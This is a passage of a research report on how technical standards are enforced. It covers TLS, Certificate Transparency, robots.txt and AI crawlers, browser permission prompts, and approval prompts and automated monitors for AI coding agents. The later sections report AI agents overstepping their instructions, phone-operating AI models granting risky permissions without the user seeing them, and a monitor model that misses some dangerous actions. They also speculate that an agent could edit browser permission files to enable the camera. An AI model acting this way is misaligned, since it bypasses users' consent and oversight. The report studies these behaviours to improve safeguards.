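Two measurements of the outcome seem to contradict each other. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) reports the TLS version in use on each site in a crawl of popular websites. TLS 1.3 appeared on 576,464 sites, TLS 1.2 on 70,395, TLS 1.1 on none and TLS 1.0 on 106. *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024) reports that around 22% of the 124 to 166 million internet addresses scanned still accepted TLS 1.0 and 1.1. That share barely changed all year, although the MUST NOT against those versions was more than three years old.

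Part of the gap arises because the larger scans include things like the settings pages of home routers. The rest comes from how TLS works. Suppose a server accepts versions 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3. A modern browser offers 1.2 and 1.3, and the two sides settle on 1.3. The connection doesn't reveal that the server would also have accepted 1.0, so the browser can't refuse the server for that. Browsers can refuse servers that support only old versions, and popular sites of that kind have nearly disappeared. A scanner can detect support for 1.0 by requesting it, but a site loses no visitors if a scanner refuses to connect.

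Servers do eventually drop old protocols, but this is a slow way to enforce a rule. Kopriva (2025), in *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025*, found that the number of web servers accepting SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS 1.0 and now about 30 years old, fell from almost 2 million to a little over 1 million that year.

### Certificate Transparency

A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and browsers keep a list of the authorities they trust. Any authority on the list can usually issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 one of them wrongly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it to intercept the traffic of internet users in Iran.

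Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible. The IETF first published it in 2013 as RFC 6962, with only experimental status. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues explain in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that the authority sends each new certificate to several public logs, whose structure lets anyone check that the operator has not removed or changed an entry. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to include the certificate. The authority usually embeds these timestamps in the certificate itself, so the website's owner has nothing to do.

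When a browser connects to the site, it verifies each timestamp's signature against its own list of recognised logs and counts the timestamps. In 2018 Chrome required two to five, including at least one from a log run by Google and one from a log run by another operator. If the certificate fails these checks, the user sees a full-page warning instead of the site. Anyone who owns a domain can also search the logs for certificates they did not request.

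The browser checks a log's signed promise to publish the certificate, not the log entry itself. To hide a certificate, an authority would need several logs to sign this promise and then break it, and auditors can catch a log that does so. A browser could not easily check that the public can see a certificate, so the designers had it check a signature instead, which it can do instantly.

Chrome's developers tightened the requirement in stages, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*. Chrome displayed a company's name if its site had an Extended Validation certificate, which was an expensive kind. From January 2015, it did so only if the certificate was logged. From June 2016, Chrome rejected new unlogged certificates from Symantec, an authority with a record of mistakes. It extended the requirement to every other authority's certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and began enforcing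 it that July.

Announcing a requirement without an immediate penalty had less effect. In October 2016, Google said the general requirement would start a year later. According to *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018), certificate authorities' use of the logs remained relatively weak after that, and Google moved the date to April 2018. By the time of Stark and colleagues' study, over 60% of the web's HTTPS traffic supported Certificate Transparency. In June 2026, Helme collected 658,294 certificates in a crawl and found embedded timestamps on 657,853 sites, or about 99.9%.

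The experimental RFC for Certificate Transparency achieved nearly complete adoption, while about a fifth of servers did not comply with a MUST NOT. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* (2021) attributes the adoption to Chrome, which has so many users that its policy makes logging effectively compulsory for every website certificate. Stark and colleagues add that a fairly small number of certificate authorities could do the work for everyone else. They doubt that the system would have succeeded if only smaller companies had backed it.

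Enforcement caused problems for people who had done nothing wrong. Users who saw the warning often clicked past it or switched to another browser. Logging also publishes the name of every site with a certificate, including names an organisation would rather keep internal. Google considered proposals to hide names and rejected them, because dishonest authorities could have used the same feature to avoid detection. Companies can switch the check off on computers they manage. Chrome's developers also left it off by default in the open-source code that other companies use to build browsers, so a browser could share almost all of Chrome's code without enforcing the rule. They did this because a product that updates too slowly might start rejecting good certificates when the list of logs changes.

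The browser makers' own rules are now the ones that matter in practice. O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, announced that Chrome would stop requiring a timestamp from a Google log. Apple began to enforce logging in October 2018 under a policy much like Chrome's, but the two no longer matched after Apple changed its policy in 2021. A certificate authority that wants its certificates to work everywhere has to satisfy both companies, whatever RFC 6962 requires.

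### Removing a certificate authority

A browser maker can also stop trusting a certificate authority altogether. In March 2017 Google's engineers reported that an investigation of 127 suspect Symantec certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec called the figure exaggerated. In April 2018 Chrome nevertheless stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when it had begun requiring Symantec to log new ones. It stopped accepting the rest that October. Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert before April 2018.

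The penalty fell largely on Symantec's customers, who had to replace working certificates because of their supplier's conduct. Google handled Entrust more gently in 2024. It cited a pattern of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, but Chrome kept accepting Entrust's existing certificates and rejected only those whose earliest timestamp from a public log was later than 11 November 2024. Because an authority can backdate a certificate but cannot forge a log's timestamp, Certificate Transparency let browser makers punish an authority without breaking its existing customers' websites. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, within months.

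Both authorities had broken rules that auditors had examined for years. Browser makers made the decision that ended their business, because the authorities' customers could not do without those browsers. No court reviewed the decision, and the browser makers judge their own evidence, although they publish most of it.

### Forged source addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries the address of the computer that sent it, but the sender can write in a false one. Attackers can flood a victim by sending small requests to many servers under the victim's address, so that the servers send their much larger answers to the victim. *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000), known to engineers as BCP 38, recommends that networks prevent this by dropping any outgoing packet whose source address does not belong to them.

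The network where a packet originates can easily check whether its source address is genuine. Networks further away find this hard, because networks legitimately carry each other's traffic and a forged packet looks like any other. The victim receives a flood of replies from innocent servers, and nothing in them shows which network let the forged requests out. A network that does not filter therefore harms others who cannot identify it, and who could not refuse its traffic even if they did.

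*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) measured how many networks follow the rule in BCP 38. Volunteers installed a program that sends packets with forged addresses to the researchers' servers. If a forged packet arrives, the volunteer's network has failed to filter it. In the year to August 2019, nearly two decades after BCP 38 was published, at least a quarter of the networks tested let such packets out. The true share could be higher, because people who volunteer to install a security test may well use better-run networks than average.

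The researchers also contacted operators whose networks failed. They recorded repairs in 352 address blocks, but about ten times as many remained unrepaired.

The program also tested the reverse case, packets that arrive from outside with a forged source address from inside the network. Filtering these protects the operator's own machines, but at least two thirds of the networks did not do it. This fits poorly with the idea that operators neglect the rule because only others benefit. Some evidently fail to filter even when they would gain, perhaps because they do not know about the problem or fear cutting off a customer by mistake. They might still have paid attention if others had refused to deal with them.

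### Privacy policies that browsers could read

Some rules fail even with a powerful enforcer. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which became a World Wide Web Consortium standard in 2002, let a website describe its privacy policy in a form that software could read. The site sent a short version, written in codes of three or four letters, with its cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser. Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, blocked certain cookies by default if another company's content on the page tried to set them without acceptable codes.

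Websites sent codes, but many sent invalid ones. Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected the short policies of 33,139 websites and used a program to check them for errors, such as codes that do not exist or that contradict each other. It found errors in 11,176, about a third, including those of 21 of the 100 most visited sites. Thousands of sites used identical invalid policies that web developers had shared as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. With the browser's default settings, 98% of the invalid policies left the cookies unblocked.

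Google later sent a policy that began "This is not a P3P policy!" Internet Explorer accepted the cookies anyway, because the P3P standard required browsers to ignore codes they did not recognise. Such a rule is a common way to keep a format extensible, but here it led browsers to accept invalid policies. A stricter browser would have caught the invalid codes, but not a site that sent valid codes and then did something else with its visitors' data. Leon and colleagues' program could not detect those sites either, so their figure of a third is a minimum.

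For both P3P and Certificate Transparency, a browser maker with a huge market share rejected whatever arrived without a token. A website could write its own P3P token in a minute, whether or not it respected anybody's privacy. In Certificate Transparency, the token is a timestamp that a certificate authority has to get from a log, whose operator signs it only on receiving the certificate. Rejection produced real compliance with Certificate Transparency because the token was hard to obtain without doing what the rule was for, but with P3P it mostly produced tokens because anyone could make one up.

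### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a browser setting that let users ask websites not to track them, through an extra line the browser sent with each request. Browser makers began introducing the setting in 2011, and a W3C working group set out to define how websites should respond to it.

Users could not tell whether a website obeyed the Do Not Track signal, and obeying it cost the site advertising income. When Microsoft decided in 2012 to turn the setting on by default, the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, said its members did not have to honour a choice the browser had made for the user. A 2013 California law required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but they could comply by disclosing that they did nothing. The W3C closed the standard's working group in January 2019 because too few companies had deployed it. Apple removed the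 setting from Safari that year, partly because trackers could use the signal to help tell users apart. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in early 2025.

Global Privacy Control, which a group of publishers, browser makers and researchers launched in 2020, is also one line in the browser's request. But California's privacy law gives residents the right to stop a business from selling or sharing their personal information, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request to stop.

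In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case brought by California's attorney general. The state alleged that Sephora had not told customers that it sold their data and had not processed opt-out requests sent through Global Privacy Control. Sephora had received notice and 30 days to fix the violations but, according to the attorney general, did not. In September 2025 California's privacy agency fined Tractor Supply, a chain of farm shops, $1.35 million, partly for failing to honour Global Privacy Control signals.

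An investigator can test for this kind of breach from outside by switching the signal on, loading the page, and watching whether the browser still sends data to advertising companies. The test finds companies that have done nothing at all, but it does not show what happens to data that a business passes on from its own servers, so a determined company could comply visibly and still sell the data that way. The law raised the chance of paying for a breach from practically zero to a level that a company's lawyers have to consider.

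Of these cases, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the law changed while the message hardly did, but it is still not very close. Global Privacy Control is narrower than Do Not Track, since it concerns the sale and sharing of data rather than all tracking, and it arrived when businesses already had to build opt-out systems for other reasons. A few penalties show that the state will act against some offenders, but they don't show that most websites comply.

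Another weakness was that most people's browsers could not send the signal without an add-on. California addressed this in October 2025 with a law that requires browser makers to include a setting for an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. The state had already required websites to respect the signal.

### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

Website owners have used a file called robots.txt since 1994 to tell crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, which parts of a site to leave alone. Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022) made the convention a standard in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, or RFC 9309. Under the standard, a crawler that has downloaded the file MUST follow the rules it can read there. But RFC 9309 also describes them as rules that crawlers "are requested to honor", and warns that they "are not a form of access authorization".

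A robots.txt request was mostly enough for search engines, because search companies want access to sites and site owners want the visitors they send. AI companies send far fewer visitors for the pages they crawl. In Cloudflare's 2025 data, Google's crawlers fetched about 3 to 30 pages for each visitor Google sent back. OpenAI's ratio reached 3,700, and Anthropic's mostly lay between 25,000 and 100,000 once the figures had stabilized. Site owners lose very few visitors by keeping such crawlers out, and many have tried to. In the robots.txt files of the most popular domains, the crawlers most often barred from a whole site belonged to AI companies or, like Common Crawl's CCBot, supplied data for training AI models.

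In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt. They varied the file on their university's websites in controlled experiments and used server logs to track 130 self-declared crawlers for 40 days. Crawlers complied less as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including those that fetch pages for AI search, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that sells publishers tools to charge AI crawlers, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in alarming publishers, and its customers are not typical websites, but the university experiments also found crawlers disobeying robots.txt.

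Unlike a privacy breach, a forbidden visit is visible to the affected party. The website's server receives the crawler's request and can refuse to answer it. Cloudflare sells a service that records breaches of robots.txt and blocks the offending crawler. Crawlers can be hard to identify, however, because they can give a false name or pose as an ordinary browser. Cloudflare therefore keeps a directory of verified bots, whose operators prove their identity through known network addresses or cryptographic signatures on their requests. A site can admit those bots and block visitors it does not recognise, though this will probably shut out some people and harmless programs.

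Site owners have much less control over what happens to a page after a permitted visit. Googlebot gathers pages both for Google's search results and for training AI models, so an owner who blocks it to avoid training also disappears from search. Owners can use a separate robots.txt entry, Google-Extended, to opt their pages out of Gemini's training. Because the same crawler still fetches those pages, owners have to trust Google to leave them out.

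In 2025 the IETF formed a working group called AI Preferences to standardise how publishers state their wishes about the use of their content. Its drafts define a vocabulary for permitting or refusing uses such as AI training, and ways to attach these preferences to a page or put them in robots.txt. A shared vocabulary would remove the excuse that a publisher's wishes were unclear. But the group's task is to express preferences, not enforce them, so on its own the standard would have about as much force as Do Not Track did. Pressure to comply is again most likely to come from outside the standard. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to following RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard.

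### Wording, power and coincidence

Set side by side, the cases show little connection between the strength of the wording and the result.

| Rule | Status of the text | Who could act on a breach | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt HTTP/2 | Optional | Browser makers | The upgrade to unencrypted HTTP/2 never spread |
| Drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | MUST NOT | Browser makers, if a server has nothing newer | TLS 1.0 in use on 106 popular sites (2026), but about 22% of all web servers accept it (2024) |
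| Log certificates | Experimental RFC | Browser makers | About 99.9% of certificates on popular sites (2026) |
| Filter forged addresses | Best current practice | Hardly anyone | At least a quarter of tested networks do not filter (2019) |
| Publish a P3P policy | W3C standard | Browser makers, if the codes are missing | Errors in a third of short policies (2010) |
| Honour Do Not Track | Unfinished standard | Nobody | W3C gave up in 2019 |
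| Honour Global Privacy Control | Signal backed by state law | Regulators | Penalties from 2022 |
| Obey robots.txt | MUST, but "requested" | Websites, if the crawler is identifiable | Compliance falls as rules get stricter (2025) |

Browser makers chose rules that were practical to enforce, often when most of the web had already complied, so these cases are not a randomized experiment. With TLS 1.0, they waited until 99.5% of Chrome's connections used something newer. Some of the adoption that seems to result from browsers' refusals therefore came before them and made them possible. Certificate Transparency is better evidence that refusal drives adoption, because certificate authorities' logging was still weak when Google set its first deadline.

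The rules that failed also differ from the others in cost, as well as visibility. Honouring Do Not Track would have cost websites advertising income, whereas a certificate authority can log a certificate automatically at little expense. A rule that is both cheap to follow and easy to check might have spread without any threat, as the newest change in web encryption suggests. Many connections now agree on keys using a method that should withstand future quantum computers. In June 2026 Helme found it on 358,115 sites, about 44% of those that responded, and attributed this to Cloudflare and Google having switched it on by default. No browser had threatened to reject sites without it. Cloudflare also saw the share of iPhone and iPad requests that supported it rise from just under 2% to 11% within four days of an Apple software update. A default in widely used software can evidently replace the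 threat of rejection, as long as the people who inherit it have no reason to switch it off, as advertisers would have had with Do Not Track.

Where refusal worked, it depended on a handful of companies. Chrome alone accounted for two thirds of the requests that Cloudflare received in 2025, so even a small change to its policy affects every website. These companies also choose which rules to enforce. Google used Chrome to make certificate authorities log their certificates, which protects Google's own domains along with everyone else's. But Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, had not built Global Privacy Control into Chrome by the time California's legislature made such a setting compulsory.

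## Browser permissions: experiments and usage data on asking the user

Browser makers have the most control over websites when a site wants something from the user's device, such as its location or camera, because a web page can reach these only through the browser. Browsers ask the user before granting access, and MCP's advice to keep a human in the loop for tool calls is based on the same idea. Browsers have asked for permission this way for more than a decade, so researchers know a fair amount about how people respond to such requests.

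### From request to answer

Suppose a script on a weather site calls the function getCurrentPosition to show a user the local forecast. A 2026 draft of W3C's *Geolocation* requires the browser to check first whether the page may use the feature. By default, advertisements and other outside content embedded in a page may not. The browser then checks that the page arrived over a secure connection. If either check fails, the script gets an error instead of a position. If the page is in a hidden tab, the browser waits until the user returns to it.

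The browser then looks up the user's earlier answer. W3C's *Permissions* (2025) gives every permission one of three states: granted, denied or prompt. The browser normally stores the state under the site's address, so permission for the weather site does not extend to any other site. If the state is "prompt", the browser asks the user and records the answer. If the user agrees, the browser gets the coordinates from the device and passes them to the script, and if the user refuses, the script gets the error.

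Checking that the connection is secure protects the permission a user gives. On an unencrypted page, anyone who controls the network could alter the script and collect the location the user meant to give to a weather site. W3C's *Secure Contexts* (2023) defines which pages count as secure, and the browser applies the test without relying on the user's judgement.

A site cannot skip the permission prompt, because its script runs inside the browser and cannot reach the phone's GPS chip directly. This makes the browser a reference monitor of the kind Anderson described, but it controls only access that goes through it. A site can still estimate a visitor's city from the internet address that comes with every request. Other programs on the computer can tamper with the user's answers, which Firefox stores in a database and Chromium in a text file. According to *User Profiles* (2025), browsers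 accept any change to these files without checking it. A coding agent with access to the whole disk could presumably edit them to let a site use the camera.

### Duties for browsers and duties for sites

W3C's *Geolocation API Specification 2nd Edition* (2016) put duties on both browsers and websites. Browsers must not send a location to a site "without the express permission of the user". The permission request must name the site, and users must be able to revoke any permission that outlasts the session. Websites must request a location only when necessary, use it only for the task it was provided for and dispose of it afterwards, unless the user expressly lets them keep it. All of these were absolute requirements, because the document used lower-case "must" as RFC 2119 defines it.

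A browser can withhold coordinates from a site, but it cannot see what the site does with them after receiving them. In the 2026 draft, W3C concedes that it is "impossible for the user agent, or this specification, to enforce these requirements" on websites. It now lists them as things that sites "ought to" do, in a part of the document marked non-normative, and reminds developers that privacy laws may apply. The duties on browsers are still requirements. This supports the view that a standard's wording depends on what can be enforced, since W3C withdrew the MUSTs that no browser could check.

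W3C's binding requirements still leave browser makers a lot of freedom. *Permissions* explains in a note that its text is "intentionally vague" about the design of the prompt so that makers can experiment. Makers also decide how long a grant lasts. The March 2026 text of *Geolocation* recommends ending it with the session, but PPC Land's *W3C updates Geolocation API standard* notes that browsers differ. A browser may refuse a request without showing a prompt, and it may use other users' behaviour to guess what this one wants. *Permissions* also lets a grant come from browser policy instead of from the user. A prompt is therefore not guaranteed, but a conforming browser gives a site no location until it has a grant, which it usually gets by asking the user.

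Software can test part of this, but no such test could establish that a user understood the permission request. One shared browser test, available on Searchfox, a site for searching browser source code, requests the user's location from an insecure page. The browser fails if it delivers coordinates or returns the wrong error code. For tests that need permission to be granted, *Permissions* defines a command that sets the answer without a click.

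If a browser maker dropped the permission prompt, the weather site would have no reason to object, because it would receive the data it had requested. Counterparty refusal, which worked well against certificate authorities, therefore doesn't protect users here. Users are protected because there are few browser makers and many people watch them. W3C's registry of permissions tracks support in only three browser engines, Chromium, Gecko and WebKit, and researchers would soon notice if one of them stopped showing the prompt.

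### Who reads the question

The prompt reliably appears, but its value depends on what people do with it. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the screen that Android phones then showed before every app installation, which listed what the app would be able to access. They surveyed 308 users online and observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. About 17% of each group paid attention to the list. Egelman (2012), a co-author, reported that 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly.

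Researchers can ask participants in a laboratory study what they understood, which they cannot learn by counting clicks. But 25 people in a laboratory are a small group in an artificial situation, and the consequences of their choices are not quite real to them.

Usage data has the opposite strengths to experiments. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) uses data that Firefox and Chrome collected on more than 25 million security warnings. These warnings fill the window when a site looks dangerous, and the user can turn back or continue. Users continued past a tenth of the malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and a quarter of those in Chrome. When the browser could not verify a site's identity, they continued past a third of the warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. People evidently heed some interruptions. But the two browsers had different users as well as different warnings,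 so these figures do not show how much of the gap was due to design.

In a field experiment, Chrome's designers tested new versions of the identity warning on real users. A layout that visibly favoured turning back raised the share who did so by nearly 30 percentage points. After Chrome adopted the design, that share rose from 37% to 62%. The designers also wanted people to understand the warning better, but reported that they had failed. Users can follow good advice without knowing the reason for it. That may be enough for a warning, because nearly everyone should turn back, but the right answer to a permission prompt differs between users.

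### Notification prompts and the user gesture

Notifications, the messages that a site can send after the user has left it, gave browser makers their biggest problem with prompts. Mozilla (2019) counted about 18 million notification requests in a month on Firefox Beta, a test version of its browser, and users accepted fewer than 3%. Almost 19% of the prompts made people leave the site at once, according to Mozilla's announcement as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Firefox Nightlies Begin Requiring User Action to Trigger Push Notification Requests*. Users accepted about 85% of requests for the camera or microphone. A site typically asks for the camera when the user has just started a video call, whereas many sites asked to send notifications as soon as the page opened. People seem to accept more willingly when a request fits what they are doing, although they may allow the camera during a call setup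 as automatically as they refuse notifications.

In April 2019, Mozilla tested limits on notification prompts in Nightly, the experimental version of Firefox, as described in gHacks' *Mozilla wants to combat Notification Spam in Firefox* (2019). For two weeks, Nightly suppressed any notification prompt that did not follow a user action. For two more weeks, it marked each suppressed request with an animated icon in the address bar. Mozilla also collected data from a small share of ordinary users, who accepted about 1% of notification prompts, according to CDRinfo's *Firefox to Limit Notification Prompts While Browsing* (2019). From Firefox 72 onwards, a site could ask for permission to send notifications only after the user had clicked, tapped or pressed a key.

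Safari already required a user gesture before a site could ask for permission to send notifications. In the Bugzilla discussion *Require user gestures for push notifications*, a participant offered to help if someone could decide to "just do it" as Safari had, but worried about how many websites the change might break. Browsers didn't need to wait for a standards body to adopt the rule. It is easy for a browser to check, since it only has to record whether a click came first. But the rule only roughly serves its purpose, because a site can wait until the user opens a menu and ask then.

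Chrome's developers studied the same problem with much more data. According to *"Shhh...be quiet!"*, 74% of Chrome's permission prompts were about notifications, and users granted only 12% of those on desktop and 23% on Android. Two studies with more than 300 million users led to a less intrusive prompt and a mechanism for deciding when to show it. Many users now never see a site's full prompt, which is odd for a system meant to give people a choice, but is probably what most of them want.

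For location, Google has gone further with a button that a site places on its page but whose appearance the browser controls, described in Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026). The request starts when the user clicks it. WICG's *The HTML Permission Elements*, a draft outside the W3C's standards process, says that limits on the button's styling ensure "that the user understands what a click on it means". These limits can stop a site from disguising the button as something else, but a person who recognises a location button may still not know that the site sells locations to advertisers.

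### How often people approve what an agent wants to do

Agent hosts adopted the permission prompt and show it far more often than browsers do. Most of the usage data comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its standard mode, it used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published a few months later, puts the figure at 97%.

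A high acceptance rate does not prove that users aren't reading the prompts, since most commands are harmless steps in a job they asked for. Users accept camera prompts nearly as often. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3% of single commands. Some of the rejected plans must come from people who wanted different software, so those rejections are not evidence of caution. Still, the rejections suggest that people engage with plans in a way they rarely do with single commands.

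Many users turn off permission prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Almost half of active users had written rules to approve commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything.

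An earlier Anthropic study linked automatic approval to experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A summary on jc-aiwiki adds that this rose to more than 40% among people with 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users apparently moved some of their supervision from before the action to during it. This is reasonable for code that they can change back, but interrupting an agent cannot undo an email it has already sent.

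Developers describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Some 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 56% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

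Anthropic tested such claims by hiring 1,053 people for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

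The experiment has weaknesses. Anthropic published it to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Real developers might well do better, but their rate would have to be far higher than 13.6% for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

People without a software background did better in a different kind of study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of travel and email. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another decided only on actions that an AI model had not already allowed. The last group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: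 spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. The table shows what share of the prompts for the seven excess actions each group approved.

| Action nobody had asked for | Every action | After a model's check | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
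| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who decided on every action refused 60% of the excess ones, over four times the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment. The conditions were about as favourable to careful reading as they are likely to get, since the sessions were short, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the prompts described each action in plain language. People still approved 40% of the excess actions, though not every approval was a mistake, because some people would welcome a call to the airport.

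Writing rules in advance gave disappointing results. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still went to a prompt, and they then approved more than the other groups did. They blocked about 40% of the excess actions, including those stopped by their "never" rules. Selection explains part of the higher approval rate, because people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much a prompt protects them.

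Prompts can also fail because they give the user too little information to judge a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval designs and found that most products show one raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Because the study covers only reports of damage, it cannot show how often approval fails, but it does show that even careful users may lack the information they need.

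### Replacing the person who clicks

Anthropic responded by no longer asking users for permission by default. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other apps. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, auto mode missed 17%.

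When the reviewing model wrongly allowed an action, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a proposed code change, did not authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic wrote in March that the switch was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Its data suggests that such users are rare, but it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

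This means that the maker of a widely used host can replace the human reviewer with another model within months. Server operators could not tell, and there is a decent argument that users are safer. A specification that required a human click would forbid the change, but one that required only "review" would permit it, along with far worse reviewers.

AI agents can also answer permission prompts in the user's place. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested AI models that operate a phone by tapping the screen, and so respond to its permission pop-ups themselves. Of the riskier requests, the GPT model granted 21%, Doubao 24%, Qwen 60% and Gemini 64%. The phone displayed the prompt correctly each time. An agent that controls a whole desktop could answer a browser's location prompt in the same way, and the browser would record the user's express permission even though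 the user had never seen the prompt.

### A short list of powers and an open one

Like a browser, a host can hold back a request until somebody approves it, but most of the conditions that make browser prompts workable are missing.

W3C's registry lists three standardised features that need the user's permission: location, notifications and push messages. Browsers ask about several others, such as the camera, but the list is still short, and each permission means the same thing on every site. The browser also writes the question, so a site cannot present a request for the camera as one for a brightness sensor.

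An MCP host gets its list of tools from the servers, and the list can change during a task. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and notes that no central authority verifies whether a tool's name and description cover everything it does. If a server's developer names a tool "tidy_notes" and the host shows the prompt "Allow tidy_notes?", the prompt repeats the wording of the developer whom the user is supposed to judge.

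A host could try to translate each tool into consequences that a user would recognise. Yan built a program that does this with a language model. For 69 of 100 tools it had not seen before, its full set of action labels matched those of human annotators. When Yan simulated a rule blocking a whole category of action, such as deleting, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. All of these tools had honest descriptions. A malicious server would write its description to fool the program, so Yan does not consider it reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

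Browser permissions are also narrow. Each approval covers one feature on one site, and in the latest *Geolocation* draft a user can choose to share only an approximate position, such as the nearest city. "Always allow" in an agent host often covers every future use of a tool, with any arguments. In the screening for a small study of MCP prompts, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" to get rid of the prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. The study's own system limits each lasting approval, for example by letting the agent email only addresses at one company. Participants gave these limited approvals about three and a half times as often as they gave lasting ones under the ordinary design. They still saw fewer prompts, and a careless approval gave the agent less access.

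The user-gesture rule has no close equivalent for agents, because people use agents to keep work going while they are not clicking. The secure-connection rule transfers better, because it restricts software without relying on anyone's attention. Its nearest counterpart for an agent is a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain folders and network addresses and lets it work freely inside them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut the number of prompts by 84%. Someone still has to set the sandbox's limits, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer requires an exception to them.

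## Card payments: what happened when liability followed the standard

Browsers and agent hosts rely on users to spot a bad request, and users usually bear the harm if they miss one. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard decide in advance which company pays for a fraud. In 2015 they used this power to get American shops to adopt a technical standard without ordering them to.

### The contracts behind a payment

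Suppose a customer pays $80 for shoes by card. The shop's terminal sends the card's details and the amount to the shop's bank, called the acquirer. The acquirer forwards them through the card network to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card, and the issuer approves or declines the payment. The customer has a contract with the issuer, the shop has one with the acquirer, and both banks have one with the network. The shop and the issuer may never have dealt with each other, but money can still move back from the shop to the issuer through this chain of contracts.

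When a thief makes a card payment, the issuer may absorb the loss or charge the payment back to the acquirer, which may absorb it or leave the shop to pay (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*). For many kinds of fraud, the network's rules determine who bears the loss.

EMVCo, which the big card networks own, writes the specifications for chip cards, known as EMV after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. It has no contract with shops and doesn't penalize anyone for ignoring EMV. The networks can impose consequences for ignoring it because banks must accept their rules to issue cards or handle card payments for shops. The bank that handles a shop's card payments then passes those rules on in its contract with the shop.

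### The rule of October 2015

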